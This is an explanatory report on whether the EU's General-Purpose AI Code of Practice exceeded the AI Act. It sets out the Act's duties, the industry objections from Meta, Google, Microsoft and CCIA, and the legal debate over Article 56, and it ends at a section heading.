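# The industry argument that the EU's general-purpose AI code went beyond the AI Act

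## The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and the code written to meet them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Chapter V of the Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as Llama and the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These duties are short and broadly worded, so the Act also provides for codes of practice, which are voluntary rulebooks that companies can follow to show they comply. Independent experts wrote the first of these, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the final text on 10 July 2025.

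From 2024 on, Meta, Google, xAI and several trade associations objected that the Code, first in draft and then in final form, contained obligations that the Act does not (the overreach argument).

### Which models the Act covers

The Act distinguishes models from systems. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model.

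A model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It gives no numerical threshold, so companies had to guess which models it covered. The Commission offered a working threshold in guidelines of July 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video.

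The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based anywhere, so American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe are providers too.

Some models carry extra duties because they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act defines this broadly, as any risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, whether through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The test for which models qualify is narrower. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Recital 111 explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.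 (A recital is an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law. It guides interpretation but creates no duty.) The Act presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and the criteria it lists include the number of users and the model's access to tools.

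*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the Code's drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind at any given time, while the computing threshold already covered about 33 models in July 2025. The paper treats the gap as a mismatch that the Commission could correct by changing the threshold. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure counts companies and the second counts models, and a single company can have several models above the threshold. By either count the group is small, and nearly all the disputes over safety measures concern it.

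### The eight duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model owes the four duties in Article 53(1):

- Under point (a), the provider must write technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and supply it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- Under point (b), it must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act.
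- Under point (c), it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting rights reservations, the statements (often called opt-outs) by which rightsholders forbid text and data mining of their works.
- Under point (d), it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Points (a) and (b) do not apply to a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, the architecture and information on usage public. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

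Providers of models with systemic risk owe four more duties, under Article 55(1):

- Under point (a), the provider must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave.
- Under point (b), it must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the development, release or use of the model.
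- Under point (c), it must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- Under point (d), it must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Act specifies some of these duties in much more detail than others. Two annexes list the minimum contents of the documentation required by Article 53(1)(a) and (b), so a reader can compare a documentation form with the relevant annex and see what the form adds. Article 55 has no comparable list. Its point (b) covers all of risk management in one sentence, and the key terms elsewhere in the article are "state of the art" and "adequate". Anyone who turns those words into instructions has to make choices that the legislators did not make.

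### Why the duties needed a code

The legislators deliberately wrote these duties in general terms. Soder and Prović describe the usual dilemma in regulating a fast-moving technology, which is that specific rules go out of date before they apply, while general ones leave companies unsure what compliance looks like. In EU product law, standards bodies then supply the detail through technical documents called harmonised standards. Once the EU has officially referenced these standards, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. That process can take years, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. Gustavo Gil Gasiola, in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), recalls that the Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for these models and that lawmakers added them only after the models had attracted attention during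 the legislative process.

Articles 53 and 55 let a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Recital 117 calls these codes a "central tool" for this. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

A provider can therefore lawfully refuse the Code, but Soder and Prović give two reasons why a company that thinks it excessive might still sign. Providers that choose another way to comply may face closer scrutiny, and the Code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. If that is right, an overstatement in the Code could affect companies that never signed it, because officials would judge their alternatives with the Code's version of each duty in mind. Fines for breaching the Act itself can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual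 turnover.

The copyright duty shows how much the drafters had to decide. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, note that rightsholders wanted strict technical measures on the use of their works for training, while providers wanted more freedom. They thought the law was uncertain enough for the Code to take either approach. Providers could therefore complain that a strict text went beyond the Act, and rightsholders could complain that a looser one fell short of it.

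### Who wrote the Code, and what is in it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the text. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups and organised the process around them. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for the copyright rules were lawyers. In its questions and answers on the final Code, the European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Besides the plenary meetings open to everyone, the Commission offered providers dedicated workshops with the chairs because it considered them the Code's main addressees. The companies that later complained of overreach therefore belonged to the group with the best access to the drafters, though this doesn't mean that the drafters agreed with them.

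The experts presented a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December 2024 and a third on 11 March 2025. Most of the objections address the third draft, the last one open to comment. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states and advises on applying the Act, published their adequacy assessment, which found that the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The duties applied from the next day, 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until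 2 August 2027 to comply.

The final Code has three chapters. Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures in all. Soder and Prović count three in the first chapter and five in the second, which leaves 32 for the third.

| Chapter | Who it is for | Duties in the Act | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers, except those with the open-source exemption | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | 3 |
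| Copyright | All providers | Article 53(1)(c) | 5 |
| Safety and Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Article 55(1)(a) to (d) | 32 |

A signatory is a company that commits to the Code or to one of its chapters. The Transparency chapter requires signatories to document their models and provides a standard form that shows which items are for the authorities and which are for downstream companies. The Copyright chapter covers how signatories collect material from the web, what they do to keep their models from producing infringing output, and how rightsholders can complain.

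The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest. A signatory writes a framework, a standing plan for finding, assessing and reducing systemic risks, and sets in advance the level of risk it will accept. According to Gasiola, it must always consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control over the model; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. The signatory tests its model against its own criteria, and if the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or withholds the model. It also reports to the AI Office on the model and on serious incidents, and in some circumstances brings in outside evaluators. Soder and Prović point out that the framework resembles the safety policies OpenAI and Anthropic had already written for themselves, but with more specific requirements, such as risk thresholds set in advance.

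The table has no entry for Article 53(1)(d), the public summary of training data. The AI Office prepared the template for that summary in parallel with the Code but separately from it, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Act requires every provider to use the template, whether or not it signs the Code, so complaints about the template's contents are separate from the argument that the Code went beyond the Act.

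### Spelling out a duty and adding one

The Commission writes in its questions and answers that the Code helps providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". Some lawyers disagreed about earlier drafts. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the first draft specified the Act's obligations but also introduced new ones, and an April 2025 analysis on Verfassungsblog argued that the third draft exceeded the Act's substantive obligations. These statements do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern three different texts, and a measure that went too far in the March 2025 draft could have been removed by July.

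They also leave open what counts as going too far. A code is meant to add detail, so greater detail cannot by itself be enough. For example, Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to identify and comply with rights reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The final Code commits signatories to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. Article 53 does not mention robots.txt, but a company that gathers training data from the web can hardly respect reservations without reading the signals rightsholders use to express them. The Code therefore specifies a method for achieving a result that the Act already requires.

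If a code required providers to send their full technical documentation to the AI Office before every release, it would create a new duty, even if a sensible one, because Article 53(1)(a) requires them to supply it only on request. A provider that kept its documentation in order and answered every request would comply with that provision but still break the code.

Most of the contested measures fall between these two examples, and whether they go beyond the Act tends to depend on how its open terms are read. For example, a measure on outside testers spells out what Article 55(1)(a) already requires if evaluation that reflects the state of the art includes testing by people outside the company, and otherwise adds to it.

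A measure in the Code adds a duty if a provider could do everything that Articles 53 and 55 require, by any method that works as well as the Code's, and still fall short of the measure. Otherwise, the measure spells out an existing duty. Whether the law permits added duties is a further question, since Article 56 directs the authorities to aim for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in those two articles.

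## Who said the Code went too far, and what they said

Companies and trade associations made the overreach argument for about eleven months, from August 2024, when no draft existed, to July 2025, when Meta refused to sign the final text. They used it for four different claims, and most of their statements ran several of these together:

- The Act does not require the measure. Anyone can check this by comparing the measure with Articles 53 and 55 and the annexes.
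- The legislators considered the idea during the negotiations and rejected it, so the drafters should not have brought it back. The evidence for this would be a proposal that the Parliament or the member states dropped.
- The measure conflicts with other EU law, or demands more than that law does. Copyright law was the usual example. A measure could have this fault even if the AI Act supported it.
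- The measure costs too much for what it achieves. This is not a claim about the drafters' mandate at all, since a duty that the Act plainly imposes can also be expensive.

An official who shows that a measure follows from Article 55 has answered the first claim and none of the others.

### The first warnings

CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of an American trade association whose members include Google and Meta, raised the matter first, in August 2024, before there was a draft to criticise. Padova and Thess (2024), two lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini, wrote its paper, *The AIA Code of Practice*, which made ten recommendations. The fourth was to avoid issues beyond the code's scope, such as interpreting EU copyright law and judging whether companies complied with it. Padova and Thess also wanted providers to have a large say in how detailed the text became, and warned that companies might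 otherwise ignore the code and rely on their own compliance methods.

CCIA's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), a press release issued on 19 December, the day the second draft came out, said the draft contained measures "already explicitly rejected by EU co-legislators". It named two such measures: mandatory testing of a model by evaluators independent of its provider (external evaluation, which most of the industry papers call third-party or external assessment), and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. CCIA warned that the Code could become "an undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process. It separately listed "far-reaching copyright measures" as going beyond the Act's scope. Neither CCIA nor the later papers that repeated the claim about rejected measures cited the relevant proposal or vote.

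On 17 January 2025, eight trade bodies, including the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), sent the Commission a joint statement. Stieffatre reports in *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU* that they said the Code would add political or legislative requirements "not foreseen in the scope of the EU AI Act". This claim concerns the Code's mandate, but Orgalim, an engineering and technology association, lists the extra requirements under "increased regulatory burden" in its website summary, *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025). The summary also lists a second complaint, that the process was too complex. The signatories represented technology, security and small businesses, many of which probably buy or adapt models rather than develop them. They were as interested in cheap and predictable access to models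 as in the providers' duties.

### Meta and Google in February 2025

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, criticized the draft at a company event in Brussels on 4 February. Stieffatre (2025) reports in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* that he called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it created "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". Meta released its Llama models with open weights at the time, so those hurdles would have affected its own products. Turner adds in *EU's AI Rules Facing Big Tech Backlash Ahead of Paris Summit* that Kaplan said Meta would not sign the Code in its current form because it exceeded the Act's scope. This is a separate objection from infeasibility, since a requirement can be impossible to meet and still follow from the Act. Kaplan does not say in either report which measures he meant.

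In the same weeks, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the draft a "step in the wrong direction". Turner reports that he criticised its provisions on copyright and external evaluation as redundant or overly demanding. As reported, he objected to the burden of the measures. The claim that they lacked a legal basis appears in papers that Google was sending to German ministries at the time.

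### The papers Google filed in Germany

Germany's Lobbyregister, the public register of those who lobby the federal parliament and government, contains much more detailed versions of the argument. One is *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (register number SG2503310326), a two-page paper on the second draft. It has no author's name on it, but the register's entry for Google Germany GmbH, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists it as one of six papers about the Code, the longest of them 102 pages, and shows that the company sent it to the Finance Ministry on 17 February 2025. This makes it Google's submission, though somebody else, such as an association, could have drafted it. Google says in the same entry that it wants a Code with workable obligations that match the requirements for providers. German ministries had no role in writing the Code, but Germany had a seat on the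 AI Board, which was due to assess it.

The paper has separate headings for "Scope Creep", "Excessive Demands" and "Economic Risk", but the first two sections both mix objections to the Code's mandate with objections to its burden. Under "Scope Creep", it objects to "unworkable" opt-outs, unclear checks on datasets acquired from others and mandatory external evaluation. It also asserts that the Code goes beyond both the AI Act and EU copyright law and revives ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected". Under "Excessive Demands", it lists exact parameter counts, details of computing infrastructure and energy use, six-monthly reports and information about data licences, and it claims that the public reporting goes beyond the Act. It also criticises the template for the public summary of training data, which is not part of the Code.

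For opt-outs and dataset checks, the paper proposes that providers be required to make only "reasonable efforts". This would make the measures easier to comply with, but it would not give them a legal basis if they lacked one.

On 25 February, Google Germany sent the Digital Ministry a longer document marked confidential, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. It gives the shared views of several model providers, whom it does not name, so the register establishes only that Google was the one to file it. The companies objected to more than twenty measures by number, and in this paper all four claims are easy to find:

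- As having no basis in the Act, they listed reporting on the energy costs and emissions of computing, a contact point for copyright complaints, and the mandatory sharing of risk-assessment tools.
- As a rejected idea, they named a measure on licence terms. It would have made providers use their licences to ensure that other companies evaluated the systems they built on a model. The companies said that legislators had discussed liability for such downstream activities at length and turned it down. This is a different example from CCIA's two.
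- On other EU law, they argued that the copyright measures reversed the burden of proof and let the AI Office interpret copyright law, a task they considered reserved for the courts. They also wanted confirmation that the Code created no general duty to monitor, citing Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
- As too burdensome, they named a commitment to repeat evaluations every six months, whether or not the model had changed.

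They wrote that giving outside evaluators access to a model's inner workings was a "red line", mainly because of security and intellectual property concerns. This objection is about risk to the companies, so it would stand even if the Act expressly required such access.

They also asked the drafters to distinguish measures that count towards legal compliance from additional ones that the Code only encourages. Of their requests, this one best fits the argument about mandate. It would have let the drafters keep extra measures as long as they labelled them as extra.

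### Reactions to the third draft

The third draft of 11 March was shorter on some points, and several critics acknowledged improvements. Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* reports that Boniface de Champris of CCIA complained of wide copyright and transparency obligations and "burdensome external risk assessments". Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, made a narrower objection that is easy to check against the Act. He said the draft still included external evaluation before and after release, which was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself".

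Others thought the draft demanded too little. Kroet also quotes Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands. He argued that copyright law requires companies to have lawful access to content, and that a promise of "best efforts" therefore did not meet the law's requirement. Fifteen rightsholder organisations had told the Commission in January that the previous draft contradicted copyright law.

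CCIA set out its case at more length on its policy blog. Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* lists "entirely new measures that have no legal basis in the AI Act":

- new definitions of open source;
- opt-out protocols that rightsholders could impose without involving AI developers;
- requirements during development, including for models that never reach the market;
- detailed rules on the make-up of evaluation teams;
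- evaluations that take account of how a model will work inside larger systems.

The list also includes external evaluation, again with the statement that legislators had explicitly rejected it. CCIA considered comparisons with earlier drafts irrelevant because it saw the Act as the only proper benchmark.

Eight industry associations in Central and Eastern Europe issued an itemised statement on 1 April. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, one of the eight, published it together with *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, a general letter from fifteen associations. The eight said that a code aligned with the Act would lower compliance costs both for model providers and for companies that build on their models. But most of their demands concerned the providers. For example, they wanted opt-out protocols other than robots.txt to count only if model developers had agreed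 to them, which would have given developers a veto.

Several of the associations' objections are about legal basis. They said a measure to limit memorisation, the tendency of a model to reproduce passages from its training data, had "no basis in the AIA or EU Copyright Directive", and that evaluating models in the context of later systems had no basis in the Act. They also rejected a measure under which opting out of AI training should not make a website harder to find in a search engine. That measure would have affected only companies that both train AI models and run a search engine, such as Google and Microsoft. The associations also made arguments about scientific evidence rather than mandate, for instance that loss of control over a model is a largely theoretical risk.

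The general letter's signatories complained of "heavy and complicated requirements" and warned against regulatory overreach, but named no particular measure. In the summary of its paper *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) objected only to expensive reporting, especially for industrial users of AI, and to a lack of adequate guidance. An industrial company that uses AI could share these concerns without having any view on Article 55.

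### Microsoft's list of amendments

The fullest set of objections to the third draft is also in the German register, under number SG2504080025. The five-page *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* likewise has no named author, but Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent it to the Economics Ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the company's entry in the Lobbyregister (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). Microsoft develops models and sells AI products and cloud services, so it had an interest both in its own duties as a provider and in where the line between models and systems fell. In February it had filed a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, asking the drafters to avoid "significant expansions or divergences from the legal text".

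The April paper welcomes the closer alignment of the transparency measures with the Act, then discusses the remaining problems one by one and proposes an amendment for most of them. It also distinguishes between the claims more clearly than the other papers do.

The paper argues that the Act provides a legal basis for asking about the computing power used to develop a model, but not the computing power used to run it afterwards, which the draft's documentation form also asked for. It makes a similar argument about near-misses (events that almost became serious incidents), because the Act mentions only actual incidents. It also cites Recital 114, which allows internal or external testing as appropriate, and asks that the Code encourage the use of outside evaluators rather than require it.

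The paper also objected that some requirements would not be useful. The draft called for an assessment of each model's risks and planned safeguards four weeks after the provider notified the Commission of the model. The paper argued that training would usually be unfinished by then, so the results would be misleading. It also found no evidence that evaluators needed the qualifications listed in the draft, such as a PhD, and argued that models should be tested only in the languages the provider claims to support. A third group of objections was that some requirements duplicated existing law. For example, the paper argued that harmful manipulation should be removed from the list of compulsory risks because Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems.

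By May the critics were again blurring these distinctions. In a joint industry statement, EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, and its co-signatories called requirements in the draft "unnecessarily complex, burdensome, and beyond the scope of the AI Act". They gave external evaluation and reporting as examples but did not say which of the three faults each had.

### The final text and Meta's refusal

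Two associations responded rather differently to the final Code on 10 July, the day it came out. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, found it simpler than the first drafts and closer to the text of the Act, but still wanted less bureaucracy and clearer wording for the broad duties to check models.

CCIA's *AI Act* (2025) was harsher. In it, de Champris said that key measures still went beyond the Act and that the copyright chapter had "worsened". He presented three measures as new: a procedure for complaints, obligations on search engines, and a loosely defined way of agreeing on further opt-outs. But the model providers had already objected to a complaints process in the second draft, and the eight associations had objected to the rule on search engines in the third.

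De Champris also mentioned external evaluation, but only as an example of measures that were "overly prescriptive and disproportionate". In December, CCIA had used it as its main example of an idea revived after the legislators had rejected it, but he did not repeat that point in this statement.

On 18 July, Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign. Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, and TipRanks together reproduce nearly all of the post. Kaplan wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but did not name any of them. He cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and Airbus, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". He said that Meta shared their concern that "this over-reach" would hold back the most advanced models in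 Europe. However, a request for more time is not evidence that any particular measure lacks a legal basis. Kaplan's version of the argument is the best known and the hardest to test, because readers have to look elsewhere for a list of the measures.

The main statements on the drafts and the final text made the following claims.

| Speaker and date | Not in the Act | Rejected earlier | At odds with other EU law | Too burdensome | Measures named |
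|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | – | – | External evaluation, rules by company size, copyright |
| Kaplan (Meta), February 2025 | Yes | – | – | Yes | None reported |
| Walker (Google), February 2025 | – | – | – | Yes | External evaluation, copyright |
| Paper filed by Google, 17 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | External evaluation, copyright, documentation, reporting |
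| Providers' joint paper, 25 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | More than twenty |
| DOT Europe, March 2025 | Yes | – | – | – | External evaluation |
| Eight associations, 1 April 2025 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | External evaluation, copyright, system-level tests and others |
| Paper filed by Microsoft, 8 April 2025 | Yes | – | – | Yes | External evaluation, documentation, near-misses and others |
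| CCIA, July 2025 | Yes | – | – | Yes | External evaluation, copyright |
| Kaplan (Meta), July 2025 | Yes | – | – | Yes | None |

Every row that names a measure includes external evaluation, which in the joint paper is one of twenty. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the critics were not independent of one another. Google and Meta belong to CCIA. Google and Microsoft both belong to Bitkom, according to their own register entries, and Bitkom signed the general letter in the spring. Some of the papers also share wording. The joint paper that Google filed in February dismisses large-scale discrimination as a risk that is "contextual and/or heavily influenced by system-level deployment decisions". Microsoft's April paper uses the same phrase about harmful manipulation. The eight associations describe the purpose of the Code in almost the same words as Google's two-page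 summary. This doesn't show who wrote what first, but the papers cannot count as separate legal opinions that reached the same result.

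## What Article 56 allows a code to contain

Article 56 sets a minimum for what a code should cover but no maximum. Most of its nine paragraphs deal with procedure. To show that a measure is unlawful, and not just missing from Articles 53 and 55, a critic therefore has to find a limit elsewhere, in the purpose of codes or in the EU treaties. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, tried to do this in detail in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), published four weeks after the code's third draft.

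### The nine paragraphs

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces the article as it stood during the drafting. Under paragraph 1, the AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" codes that contribute to the proper application of the Act. Paragraph 3 lets it invite providers and national authorities to take part, while civil society, industry, academics and independent experts "may support the process". Neither paragraph specifies who should write a code, and the AI Office chose to have independent chairs write the text.

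Paragraph 2 contains the minimum. The AI Office and the AI Board must aim to ensure that codes cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including four matters:

- how providers keep their documentation up to date as markets and technology change;
- how detailed the public summary of training content should be;
- what types of systemic risk exist at EU level, and where they come from;
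- how providers assess, manage and document those risks, in proportion to their severity and probability.

The word "including" means the list is not exhaustive. Copyright, for example, is not on it, but a code has to deal with copyright because Article 53 requires a copyright policy. The training summary is on the list, but the Commission covered it in a separate template, so on that point the Code contains less than paragraph 2 provides for.

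The last item is the broadest. Recital 116 adds that codes should focus on "specific risk assessment and mitigation measures", so a code that only repeated the Act's instruction to assess and mitigate risks would not be specific enough.

Under paragraph 4, codes should set out their objectives, contain commitments or measures (with performance indicators where appropriate), and take account of all interested parties, including people the models affect. Under paragraph 5, participants should report regularly to the AI Office on their actions and the results. The indicators and reporting commitments "shall reflect differences in size and capacity" between participants. This weakens one of CCIA's complaints from December 2024, that legislators had rejected different treatment for smaller and larger developers. Legislators may have rejected some version of it, but the Act requires it for indicators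 and reporting.

Article 56(6) originally provided for the adequacy assessment and, separately, for the Commission to approve a code. In the assessment, the AI Office and the Board check whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The paragraph did not require them to check whether the code went beyond those duties. A favourable result is therefore poor evidence against the overreach argument, because a code could pass however much it added to them.

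Paragraph 7 lets the AI Office invite providers to adhere to a code. Providers whose models pose no systemic risk may limit their adherence to the Article 53 duties. Gustavo Gil Gasiola, writing on Verfassungsblog in July 2025, thought this wording suggested that only such providers could sign selectively. The European Commission, however, accepted in its *General FAQ* (2025) for signatories that a provider could opt out of chapters, though it would then lose the Code's help in demonstrating compliance on those subjects.

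Paragraph 8 concerns updates to the code, particularly once standards emerge. Paragraph 9 allowed the Commission to write "common rules" for the same duties if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The Commission would do so in an implementing act, a binding measure that applies a law uniformly. A committee of member state representatives votes on the draft.

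### What "at least" permits

Defenders of a demanding code can read "at least" literally, since legislators who wanted to confine codes to Articles 53 and 55 could have left the words out. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 56 support this reading. They provide for performance indicators and regular reports on the implementation of commitments from companies that take part in a code, and Articles 53 and 55 mention neither. Signatories are therefore expected to do some things that other providers need not do, so the strictest version of the overreach argument, that a code may contain nothing beyond Articles 53 and 55, does not fit the text.

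Critics can reply that the sentence refers to "obligations provided for" in the Act, so anything a code covers beyond the minimum should also be an obligation from another article of the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the early drafting period, partly supports them. Its example of a further subject for the Code was the duty in Article 52(1) to notify the Commission of a model that meets or will meet the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission also said the Code should not, for example, define the Act's key concepts, change the criteria for systemic risk, or lay down how the AI Office would enforce the rules.

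But the same document accepted that signatories might commit to reporting "additional information" and to involving third parties throughout a model's life, if this was necessary for providers "to effectively comply with their obligations". This gave the drafters less freedom than the words "at least" alone, but much more than CCIA or Google wanted. It also left room for disagreement, because people who disagree about what good risk assessment involves will also disagree about what is necessary for it.

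Critics have a better argument based on the purpose of codes, which is to demonstrate compliance with the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Carrying out a measure that no duty requires does not demonstrate compliance with any of them. Article 56 does not forbid such a measure, but a company that wants the benefit of a chapter has to accept every measure in it, including any that no duty requires.

### General validity, and whether the Code ever had it

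The second half of the original paragraph 6 allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". The Act does not define general validity. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), a paper from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, describes two possible meanings. One comes from German labour law, where the state can extend a collective agreement to companies that never signed it. On that model, approval would have made the Code binding on every provider. The other comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which approval would only make a code valid across the EU. The Commission had never used its GDPR power when the paper appeared in March 2025, so there was no precedent.

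The paper leans towards the binding meaning. It argues that common rules under paragraph 9 would apply to everyone, and that companies should not be worse off for having signed a code. That is hard to reconcile with Recital 117, under which providers may demonstrate compliance by other adequate means if they "choose not to rely" on a code. The European Commission had also given a milder explanation in 2024, saying that approval would make adherence a means of demonstrating compliance and leave other means available.

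The choice mattered for the overreach argument because, under the German model, a company such as Meta would have had to carry out measures it had rejected, whether or not the Act contained them.

Many lawyers expected the Commission to use its power to approve the Code by implementing act. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) predicted that it would, and Gasiola described approval as the step before providers could adhere. The Commission seems never to have approved the Code this way. It published an opinion on 1 August 2025, according to CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Commission's FAQ for signatories cites only the adequacy assessment as the basis for relying on the Code and does not mention an implementing act. When legislators removed the power in 2026,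 they explained that codes did not strictly need such approval, and they mentioned no existing act that had granted it.

### Ebers's argument

Ebers wrote before any of this was settled. His argument has five steps:

1. The Code will count as part of EU law, as harmonised standards do, and must therefore respect the rule of law.
2. It will take effect only if the Commission approves it by implementing act.
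3. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an implementing act may neither amend nor supplement the law it implements.
4. The third draft supplements the AI Act, because it contains requirements that the Act does not.
5. If the Commission approved the draft unchanged, it would exceed its powers.

He did not object that the extra requirements were unreasonable. His point was that only the legislators could add them, however sensible they were.

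#### Is the Code part of EU law?

The comparison with standards rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. James Elliott (2016) began as a dispute between an Irish builder and its stone supplier, and concerned a European standard for such material. A private standards body had written the standard, but the Court held that it formed part of EU law. The Commission had requested and supervised the work, an EU directive governed its content, and the standard had legal effects once the Commission published a reference to it. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), two non-profit organisations sought free access to standards on toy safety and nickel. The Court ruled in their favour because it again found the standards to be part of EU law, and stressed that products meeting a harmonised standard benefit from a presumption of conformity.

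The Code resembles these standards in that the Act provides for it, the AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission assessed the result. But Ebers's argument also depends on the Code's legal effect, which he bases on a presumption of conformity derived from Articles 53(4) and 55(2). *The AI Act's GPAI Code* also assumes that the Code carries this presumption. Those provisions mention a presumption only for harmonised standards. They say that a provider may "rely on" codes to demonstrate compliance, and Recital 117 draws the same distinction.

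A presumption of compliance would oblige the authorities to treat a company as compliant until they showed otherwise. A company can cite its reliance on a code to support its claim of compliance, but the Commission can still find that the company falls short of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) noted within two weeks of the Code's publication that the Code gave no such presumption. The law firm Metaverse Law also cites the Code's warning that adherence is not necessarily evidence of compliance.

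Ebers's second reason is that the Code will in practice shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the duties. He was probably right about that. But practical influence is not the kind of legal effect the Court relied on in the two standards cases, so the first step of his argument remains unsettled.

Ebers also criticised the drafting procedure. A separate EU regulation governs how standards bodies work, but only the loosely worded Article 56 governed the drafting of the Code. He complained of a compressed timetable, close to 1,000 participants, lead drafters with little experience of law or standardisation, and no role for Parliament or oversight by member states. The complaint about member states goes too far, because they sat on the Board that had to assess the Code and would have voted on any implementing act. Ebers called on the Board to examine the draft critically.

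#### Did the Code need an implementing act?

Ebers had good reason to think so in April 2025. In its 2024 explanation, the European Commission linked the Code's use as a means of compliance to approval by implementing act. Article 53(4) also refers at one point to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, and that word fits formal approval better than a published opinion.

However, the original paragraph 6 said that the Commission "may" approve a code, which makes approval optional. The first sentence of Article 53(4) also lets providers rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56" without mentioning approval. By the summer the Commission had settled on the interpretation that approval was optional, and providers began relying on the Code after the adequacy assessment. This step of the argument therefore failed in practice, because the Commission did not adopt an act that could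 have exceeded its implementing powers.

#### Where specifying ends and supplementing begins

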